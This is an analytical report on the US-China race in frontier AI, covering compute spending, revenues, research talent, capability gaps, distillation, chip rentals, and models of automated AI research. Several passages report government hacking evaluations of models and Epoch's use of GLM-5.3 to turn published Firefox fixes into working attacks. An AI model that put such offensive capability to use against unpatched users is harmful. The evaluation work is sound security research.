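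Of these measures, capital spending is the best guide to the race for frontier models because it pays for the chips. American companies outspend Chinese companies six to one, which is close to the seven-to-one American advantage in computing power. But Chinese companies get less for their money. If the AI Futures Project is right that export controls make their compute 60 per cent more expensive, American companies are buying more than nine times as much compute this year.

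### Why Chinese companies earn so little from AI

Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, breaks this down by annualised revenue, which projects a company's current sales over a full year. Anthropic had about $65 billion and OpenAI about $40 billion. ByteDance led the Chinese companies with $4 billion, followed by Alibaba with $2.4 billion, Zhipu with $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek with about $1 billion each, and MiniMax with $0.8 billion. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to their models and leave out any extra advertising or shopping revenue that AI brings in.

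Chinese developers have small revenues despite having many users. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million users a month, but few Chinese users pay, and those who do pay less than Americans. Chinese developers also tend to release open-weight models, which other companies can sell access to. Zhipu released one such model in August 2026, and within a day 12 competitors were offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Zhipu's share of the model's use there fell from 88 to 22 per cent in 20 days. DeepSeek receives only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on its models. Releasing the weights helps Chinese models spread around the world, but it leaves their developers with less money for the next model.

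### Will investors keep paying?

American developers also spend more than they earn, and investors have to cover the losses. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that expenses were two to three times revenue at Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu, and that compute was the largest cost at all three. In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were burning more than $30 billion in cash a year, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*.

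Fast growth makes the losses easier to finance. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* shows the two companies' combined annualised revenue rising from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. If they were still burning $30 billion a year in August, that would be less than a third of their annualised revenue. Epoch expects this growth to slow as the companies approach the size of the world's largest firms.

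The companies that build the data centres may face a greater risk, because they have to pay for them years before they know how much AI their customers will buy. Free cash flow is the money a company has left from its operations after capital spending. For Google, Amazon and Meta combined, it fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report. Of the four largest data-centre operators, only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow. The big technology companies' combined market value fell by almost $900 billion after they published their latest results.

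The others can keep building only if they borrow or sell shares. Rhodium calculates that five American hyperscalers raised a net $163 billion from debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to sell another $85 billion of securities, and Meta $95 billion. If lenders stop believing that AI will earn the money back, the companies will have to scale back their plans, even if the technology keeps improving.

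But American spending would have to fall by more than four-fifths to match China's, and even if it halved, it would still be almost three times China's. A crash could also hurt China. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026, and Rhodium expects further growth to depend on the Chinese stock market.

The Chinese state could protect part of the country's AI build-out from a crash. State-linked sources provided over 60 per cent of the capital for Chinese AI chips and servers, according to a Rhodium analysis reported in TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować*. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the analysis, doubts that the government will finance the frontier laboratories directly. China could therefore keep building chip factories through a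 worldwide slump while its frontier laboratories ran short of money.

### Where the top researchers work

Researchers are harder to count than dollars. The fullest recent attempt is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. It uses researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a top machine-learning conference, as a sample of the research elite. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Using AI tools, Ma and Yang tracked 10,280 of them, about 40 per cent, and recorded where each took a first degree and where each worked in the year after the conference.

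The table compares their results with those of the previous edition. It includes the more exact workplace shares from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* and figures calculated from the head counts in Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. "Chinese-trained" and "American-trained" describe where a researcher earned their first degree, regardless of citizenship.

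| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Work in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 13% |
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| American-trained researchers who work in the United States | about 90% | 89% |
| Chinese-trained researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-trained researchers in the United States for each American-trained one in China | 46 | 30 |

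China overtook the United States because it trained many more researchers and kept a larger share of them. The number of researchers in the United States did not fall. NeurIPS grew from 9,617 authors in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025. If the samples are representative, the number of authors working in the United States rose from about 4,500 to 8,800, and the number working in China rose from about 2,600 to 10,400.

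Researchers who move between the two countries still mostly go to America. In the study's sample, the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. These balances reflect moves made over many years rather than in a single year. China's loss is the 5,903 people with Chinese first degrees minus the 4,174 people who work in China. Someone who moved to California in 2008 still counts as an American gain, so the American balance could stay positive for years after people stopped coming.

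The number of new arrivals seems to have fallen sharply. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports Stanford's finding that the migration of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent. Researchers who have settled there mostly stay. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up a sample of authors from the 2019 conference to see whether Chinese researchers were leaving. Of 100 who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still in the United States in 2025 and only ten had returned to China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

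### What a conference count misses

A sample of conference authors may miss a frontier laboratory's most valuable engineers, who run training on tens of thousands of chips and find improvements that their employer keeps secret. Peking University took first place from Google in the Carnegie ranking of institutions between 2022 and 2025, possibly in part because Google's staff now publish less of their work.

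A student who helped with one experiment also counts as much in the sample as the inventor of a new method. Ma and Yang could track only people with online profiles that listed their education and current job. Other counts show a similar pattern, with somewhat different numbers. 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), which summarises an article by Ma in the Washington Post, cites The Economist's finding that 51 per cent of NeurIPS authors in 2025 had started their studies in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019.

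There is less evidence about who works in American laboratories. The Economist found that 15 per cent of the people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. According to a leaked list, half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. America's lead in industry therefore depends partly on people trained in China.

In April 2025, the Hoover Institution, working with Stanford HAI, published a study tracing the careers of the researchers behind five foundational papers by DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had also studied at American institutions, but most of those had returned to China. Hoover calls this a "one-way knowledge transfer" in China's favour. The description fits DeepSeek, but the study covers only people who chose to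 work for a Chinese company. The Carnegie follow-up began with Chinese researchers in America and found that few had left. The Hoover study still shows that China can staff a strong laboratory mostly with people who never studied in the United States.

### Visas and research funding

Ma and Yang give two likely reasons more Chinese researchers stay at home: China's AI industry offers more jobs, and American visas have become harder to get. A proclamation from President Trump's first term restricts entry for graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's programme for sharing technology between civilian industry and the military. Ma also says pay at Chinese AI companies has come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

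Washington can change its visa rules within months, but it can do little about the number of good jobs in Beijing. Ma wants the proclamation repealed, arguing that America's rapid progress in AI has relied heavily on talent from China. Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, adds that Chinese nationals have sustained graduate programmes in engineering and computer science, staffed laboratories and founded American technology firms.

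Supporters of the restrictions worry that some of these students will take American technology home. Simon accepts that theft of intellectual property and undisclosed conflicts of interest are real problems. But a student turned away can join a Chinese laboratory instead, so a ban protects some secrets while giving a rival more staff. Federal research grants pay for many of the doctoral places that first bring foreign researchers to the United States. Cutting those grants would keep out many of the same people as a visa ban, without improving security.

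China can also keep its researchers from leaving. New rules allow Beijing to bar citizens from going abroad for months or even years if they have broken export controls in a way that threatens industrial or technological security.

### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

The AI Futures Project thinks that China's talent will not offset its shortage of compute. It argues that neither country can keep a large advantage in ideas for long, because laboratories constantly learn each other's methods by reading papers, studying rival models and hiring rival staff. It also doubts that China has the better researchers overall, because American companies recruit worldwide. This second argument has weakened as fewer researchers come to the United States.

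The group mainly argues that experiments need chips. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it, usually on a smaller model, and a thousand researchers sharing one cluster mostly wait their turn. The group modelled an extreme case in which AI systems made the research workforce 1,000 times larger, with every new worker as productive as the best human researchers. Even then, progress was only 25 times faster. The group concludes that it would hardly matter if China had two to four times as much human talent.

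One can test that conclusion by assuming that the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers:

S = N^a, where a = ln 25 / ln 1,000 ≈ 0.47

Here S is the speed of progress and N is the size of the workforce, both relative to the starting point, with compute held constant. Doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. That is a large effect, so the group's own numbers do not quite support its dismissal of talent. Returns may diminish faster than this, since the model also assumed that the average researcher became better.

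In the Carnegie sample, however, China has only 1.2 times as many top researchers as the United States, not four times as many. By the same formula, that would speed up progress by about 8 per cent. China's shortage of compute would matter far more. Suppose that doubling both researchers and compute doubles the speed, so that compute has an exponent of 0.53. With a seventh of America's compute and equal numbers of researchers, China would progress at about 35 per cent of the American speed. With 1.2 times as many researchers the figure would be 38 per cent, and with four times as many, 68 per cent. The formula is crude, but on these assumptions talent could make up for much of a compute shortage only if China's advantage in researchers became several times larger.

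Company budgets also suggest that compute matters more than staff. The AI Futures Project estimates that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. However, that compute also serves customers, so the budget is weak evidence of how much an extra researcher would contribute to an experiment.

The best reply is that laboratories with far less compute have stayed close to the leaders. Stanford's 2026 survey found a performance gap of just 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, The Next Web reports, although American private investment was 23 times China's. The six-to-one ratio in capital spending is less striking, but the small performance gap is still hard to explain if compute decides everything. DeepSeek also shows how much good engineering can save. Epoch estimates that it keeps 70 to 80 per cent of what it charges for access to its V4 models after paying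 to run them, partly because it has made them so cheap to run. That lets it put more than 70 per cent of its compute into training.

The AI Futures Project thinks people have exaggerated how cheaply DeepSeek works. Early reports said training its best-known model cost $6 million, but the group cites a later analysis that put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion. It says DeepSeek succeeded because it had bought large numbers of chips just before export controls took effect.

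Who is right depends on whether Chinese laboratories keep up through their own ideas or by reusing other people's. If they rely mostly on published methods and distillation, good researchers can help them follow the Americans closely but not overtake them. If they rely mostly on their own ideas, a larger Chinese workforce could eventually put China ahead despite its shortage of chips. The small gap between Chinese and American models is consistent with either explanation.

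Kaiming He's career shows why it is hard to credit an idea to one country. He studied at Tsinghua University and was working at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing when he and his colleagues published ResNet, a method for training neural networks with many layers. According to a count by Nature, their paper is the most cited of this century, and nearly all generative AI models use its central idea. Once the method was public, Chinese and American developers could both use it. He now works at MIT and Google DeepMind.

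## How far ahead are American models, and why is the gap only months?

Chinese models have matched the best American ones about seven months later, on average. Epoch AI bases this figure on its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American, and the delay has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

Most later estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these estimates are a rough guide to the national gap, though they leave out any better model that a Chinese company keeps closed. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and on tests by two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4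 Pro, as CAISI (2026) describes, and later GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai (CAISI (2026) gives those results). The British figure comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Test | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
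| CAISI's tests in five fields, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI's overall assessment, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| UK AISI's hacking tests, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The British range covers two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as American models four months older. On simulated multi-step attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so Chinese models were catching up at hacking. Epoch's October figure shows no further narrowing, although it comes from different tests.

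A model six months behind can still be dangerous. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Epoch later used the model to turn published Firefox security fixes into attacks that would work against users who had not yet received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

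In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by two government institutes, reached a different conclusion about the model's hacking ability.

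Testers gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scored how far it got towards taking over the target. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which was being able to run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts.

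The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. The simulated network also had no defenders. The assessment covers only hacking, and Kimi K3 may be weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming.

These results show a weakness in measuring the gap in months. UK AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Three months after that jump, Kimi K3 was still far behind. The usual method finds the older American model that a new Chinese one equals, so it measures a past lead. Strategy depends on the lead that today's best American model holds, and nobody knows how long that lead is until China has caught up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*,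 scaling01 says this current lead affects who controls the future.

### Why some comparisons show almost no gap

The United States and China look much closer when the gap is measured as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* reports that users who compare the two countries' best models find their answers nearly indistinguishable.

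CAISI's statistical method helps explain how a gap of a few per cent can go with a gap of eight months. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI measures ability on a scale where every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). By this measure, DeepSeek should have an 89 per cent chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99 per cent of the time, but only a 7 per cent chance on one that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. A test full of easy questions therefore shows little of the difference. GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent and DeepSeek 97 per cent on one mathematics contest, but they scored 78 and 44 per cent on CAISI's private programming test.

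Preference votes have the same problem, because most people's questions don't need the best model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that voters chose OpenAI's GPT-5 over its much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. Businessweek's test was similarly easy. It asked seven models to build an online coffee shop, and most produced one that worked perfectly. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and only $4.35 with OpenAI's budget model. For a business that wants a website, price matters more than a lead of several months.

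Developers can also train for well-known tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind American models. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, included two that were not public, and found a gap of eight months. Epoch thinks models trained by distillation may be especially likely to do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere.

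All these gaps are measured between public releases, so they leave out unreleased models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The tests can also be unfair to Chinese models. UK AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them and thinks it slightly underestimated their ability.

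### Turning compute into months

The United States has 16 times as much compute but leads by months rather than many years, mainly because frontier AI improves so fast.

Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Suppose it grows by a factor of g every year in both countries, and the leader has R times as much computing power as the follower. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown R-fold:

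g^t = R, so t = ln(R) / ln(g)

Here t is the lead in years. If computing power grows fivefold a year and better algorithms triple its value each year, g is 15. An advantage of 16 to 1 then gives a lead of ln(16) / ln(15) = 1.02 years, or about 12 months. The table shows the lead in months for other values. The lowest growth rate in the table combines threefold progress in algorithms with the fourfold growth in training compute that the Council of Economic Advisers reports.

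| American compute advantage | g = 12 | g = 15 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| 10 to 1 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| 16 to 1 | 13.4 | 12.3 | 9.8 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, even large changes in compute change the lead only a little. At g = 15, doubling the United States' compute advantage would add three months to its lead.

In a similar estimate described by ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress finds that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese rent abroad, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. A 16-fold lead worth 13 months implies growth of about 13-fold a year. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many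 chips, which agrees with the formula, since 13^(6.5/12) is about 4.

The match with the measured gap of six or seven months is impressive, but it depends on using the ratio of 16. With the national ratio of seven to one and g = 15, the predicted lead is 8.6 months, so distillation would explain less than two months. The laboratory ratio is probably the better guide, since laboratories build the models. But a laboratory can put a large part of its chips into one model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes this point about export controls, which are less effective at stopping a single training run than at holding back a whole industry.

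The formula also assumes that algorithms improve equally fast in both countries. If Chinese developers could not learn from American research, they would probably fall further behind than the formula predicts.

### Distillation

A developer that distils a rival's model copies its answers and, where it can, its reasoning. Distillation has become more valuable as American companies have changed how they train their models. They now use more than half their compute for methods related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes. A Chinese company can copy the results without paying for the failed attempts.

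In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them, mostly about programming and using software tools. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and that Alibaba had collected 151 million of them.

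The Alibaba case weakens an earlier argument that only small companies need to distil. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argued that large companies can train on data from their other businesses, and noted that Anthropic had not caught any of them distilling.

Anthropic's figures are better evidence of how much copying took place than of how much it helped. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, while DeepSeek's R1 model can be distilled with about 4 billion. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from R1 in this way scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics contest, close to R1's own 79.8, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9. Epoch concludes that distillation could make a given amount of compute several times more effective, though probably not ten times.

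Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, is more sceptical. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils models, and says the copied data mostly gives a model a starting point for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains. Chinese companies could also pay experts at home to write similar data, but that is slower and costs more. If he is right, cutting off distillation would set China back for a while and restore some of the American lead.

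Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. An institute at Fudan University in Shanghai says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared information about distillation to curb Chinese competitors, using a body they had set up for safety research. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the matter, since the accused Chinese companies sell cheaper alternatives to its models.

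In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House took the American companies' side but claimed that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic disputes this in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026), citing the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Kimi K3's failure at the hardest stage of the browser test fits the White House's view better, though it doesn't prove that distillation caused the failure.

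Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to close this channel by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect suspicious requests. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Grey-market resellers already offer Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Programming is especially hard to protect because a customer's computer has to receive the model's code and commands, so a rival can record both and test whether the code works.

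### Published research and people who change jobs

Chinese developers can learn much from Americans without breaking any rules. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length, several laboratories built similar models within months, sometimes with several times less compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Followers who already know that an approach works can avoid paying for many failed experiments. ChinaTalk adds that laboratories that wait a few months can buy training data and practice problems for reinforcement learning far more cheaply than the first customers did.

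But American companies can read Chinese research too. Most of China's frontier laboratories publish their models openly, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. DeepSeek has also published several methods that save compute. Epoch therefore doubts that China's net gain from the exchange of ideas is large enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Even a laboratory that copies a new method perfectly needs time to use it. Epoch gives the example of a three-month training run, during which the leader keeps improving.

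American laboratories could slow the spread of their ideas by publishing less, but they can't hide what a released model can do, and their staff talk to friends and change employers. Epoch finds that researchers move in both directions between rich and poor laboratories. Junior researchers earn more at the American ones, about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still around twice as high after adjusting for living costs.

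### Theft of weights and secrets

A thief who copied a model's weights would get the whole model at once, without the losses that come with distillation. There is much less public evidence of weight theft than of distillation. The best-known account is a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which China steals both algorithmic secrets and finished weights but never fully catches up.

Going by the compute formula, theft might not be enough for China to keep up. Stolen weights would bring it level with one American model, but it would still have only a sixteenth as much compute for running that model and developing the next, so it would have to steal each successor to stay level. Algorithmic secrets would help for longer because they make every later training run more efficient. If China were a year behind in algorithms and stole everything it lacked, a threefold gain in efficiency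 would narrow the gap by ln(3) / ln(15) of a year, or about five months.

Better security would narrow this channel, but it conflicts with one way of preventing distillation. If American companies kept their best models private for longer, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to distill, but spies would have more reason to steal the unreleased weights.

### Rented chips abroad

Besides using smuggled chips, Chinese companies can rent chips that they are not allowed to buy. Tencent has an agreement to use top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

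Washington has since tightened its rules. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. If rentals provide a third of the compute that China can use to train its best models, as ChinaTalk estimated, losing all of them would raise a 16:1 American compute advantage to 24:1. Under the formula, that would add less than two months to the American lead, well short of the six months in the title of ChinaTalk's earlier analysis of remote access. But the formula treats all chips as equally useful, and a laboratory that has to move its training to Huawei chips could lose much more time.

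In late November, Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months as the limits on rentals and distillation take effect. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a widely used index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that difference comes from a recent change in how the company calculates the index.

The next few Chinese releases will be a better test. If both channels stay mostly closed and the Institute for Progress is right, the gap should widen towards 13 months. If Chinese models instead stay six or seven months behind, that would support the simpler explanation in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) that Zhipu keeps up because it is very good at building models.

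## Would a lead grow or shrink?

The formula that converts a compute advantage into months of lead assumes that both countries keep improving at the same steady rate. If they do, a seven-month American lead stays at seven months as long as the United States keeps its advantage in chips. Such a lead would help American companies but give the United States little power over China.

People who expect American dominance think the lead will grow. Some think AI will speed up AI research, some think the leader will reinvest its gains faster than rivals can, and others think economic growth will start to favour whoever is ahead. Sceptics reply that rivals copy new technologies, and that a country gains more from using AI widely than from having the best model.

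### What automated research would do to a six-month lead

Suppose Chinese laboratories are six months behind when American AI systems take over AI research and make it five times as fast. Over the next six months, the Americans make as much progress as would have taken 30 months at the old pace, while the Chinese only reach the point where the Americans were when the speedup began. If Chinese research then speeds up equally, China remains six months behind, but closing that gap would take 30 months at the old pace. In the AI Futures Project's extreme case, where research goes 25 times as fast, it would take 150 months.

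Such a gap might not last. If research hit a limit, the leader would stop there and the follower would reach the same point six months later. To keep its lead, the leader would have to do something irreversible in the meantime or keep the follower from automating its own research.

It is also uncertain whether the acceleration would keep going. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why this doesn't follow. With the number of human researchers and chips held constant, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating only if

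s + r × c > 1

When algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, the pace of discovery changes by s per cent before counting any help from AI, and AI systems become c per cent more capable. Each 1 per cent gain in AI capability raises the pace of discovery by r per cent, so the total change is s + r × c per cent. If no one adds researchers or chips, progress speeds up when this total is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. In most industries s is well below 1, because people make the easy discoveries first. With illustrative values of s = 0.3 and c = 0.8, the total is 0.7 if r = 0.5, and progress slows. If r = 1, the total is 1.1, and progress speeds up.

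Cunningham and colleagues then put real data into their model, using Epoch's Capabilities Index to measure capability. They calculate that, for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, based on how much faster engineers say AI makes them. By this estimate, no self-sustaining acceleration has begun. They add that the gain has been rising and that their model doesn't rule out an acceleration in the near future.

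The 9 per cent figure and the threshold are both rough. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve across the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, and no laboratory has published how much compute its AI researchers use. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which buys more chips, so AI progress could speed up even if better algorithms alone were not enough.

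Even a real acceleration could end quickly if AI were good at only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary steps whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency and the other two terms are the efficiencies of the steps. If the steps start out equal and AI makes the second require almost no resources, overall efficiency only doubles. Further progress then depends on the step AI can't improve. AI might also become very good at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at the work that makes a country rich.

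The most important bottleneck in the contest between the United States and China is the compute needed for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If automated researchers also need large experiments, the country with more chips will get more out of these researchers, and the American advantage in compute will matter more than it does today. If automated researchers can find better algorithms mostly by reasoning and running small tests, a Chinese laboratory with a few clever ideas could start its own intelligence explosion.

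### How much AI research does AI already do?

Anthropic, which publishes some of the most detailed figures, rates its research and engineering work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use on its own. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", its model Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at this level rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. AI either led or collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

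Anthropic worked out these shares from its own records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Outside tests also show fast progress, though on easier tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results, a much easier task than deciding which experiment is worth running. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later.

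A large share of automated work can produce a surprisingly small gain in speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and k is how many times faster it gets. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI made 90 per cent of the work ten times as fast, the total gain would be 5.3-fold, and speeding up that 90 per cent further could never raise it above tenfold. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces so much code.

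Staff surveys are an unreliable way to estimate the effect. Anthropic relied partly on one in its February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's own research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The same doubt applies to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9 per cent, which rests on what engineers report. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that research might speed up substantially before AI automates all of it.

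Anthropic describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Progress could stall, which the company considers unlikely. AI could keep making research more efficient while people choose its direction, so that a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI could take over its own improvement completely. Anthropic places itself on the second path. Its figures cover only one American company, so we cannot tell from them whether American laboratories are automating research faster than Chinese ones.

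### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

A lead could also grow through ordinary business. A country that uses AI widely learns from that use, builds better models and then finds more uses for them. Tobias Sytsma uses a model of decisive economic advantage, written for RAND, to work out when this cycle would be enough to keep a follower from catching up.

The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: in technology (x), in deployment, meaning how much work AI does across the economy (z), and in hardware (h). All are logarithms of ratios, so when a gap doubles, the ratio is squared, for instance from 1.5 to 2.25. Sytsma gives the leader a head start and then takes it away. If there is enough hardware, the gaps in technology and deployment then change as follows:

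rate of change of x = λx·x + β·z

rate of change of z = ρ·x + λz·z

The two λ terms describe how the gaps change by themselves. They are negative when rivals copy and catch up, so λx = −0.15 means that the technology gap would close by about 15 per cent a year. β is the strength of learning from deployment, and ρ is how strongly better technology encourages more deployment. If both λ terms are negative, the gaps grow when

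βρ > λxλz

RAND calls this the development flywheel. The table shows the results for λx = −0.15 and λz = −0.20, which make the right-hand side 0.03.

| β and ρ, each | βρ | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | The gap halves about every 10 years |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | The gap doubles about every 26 years |
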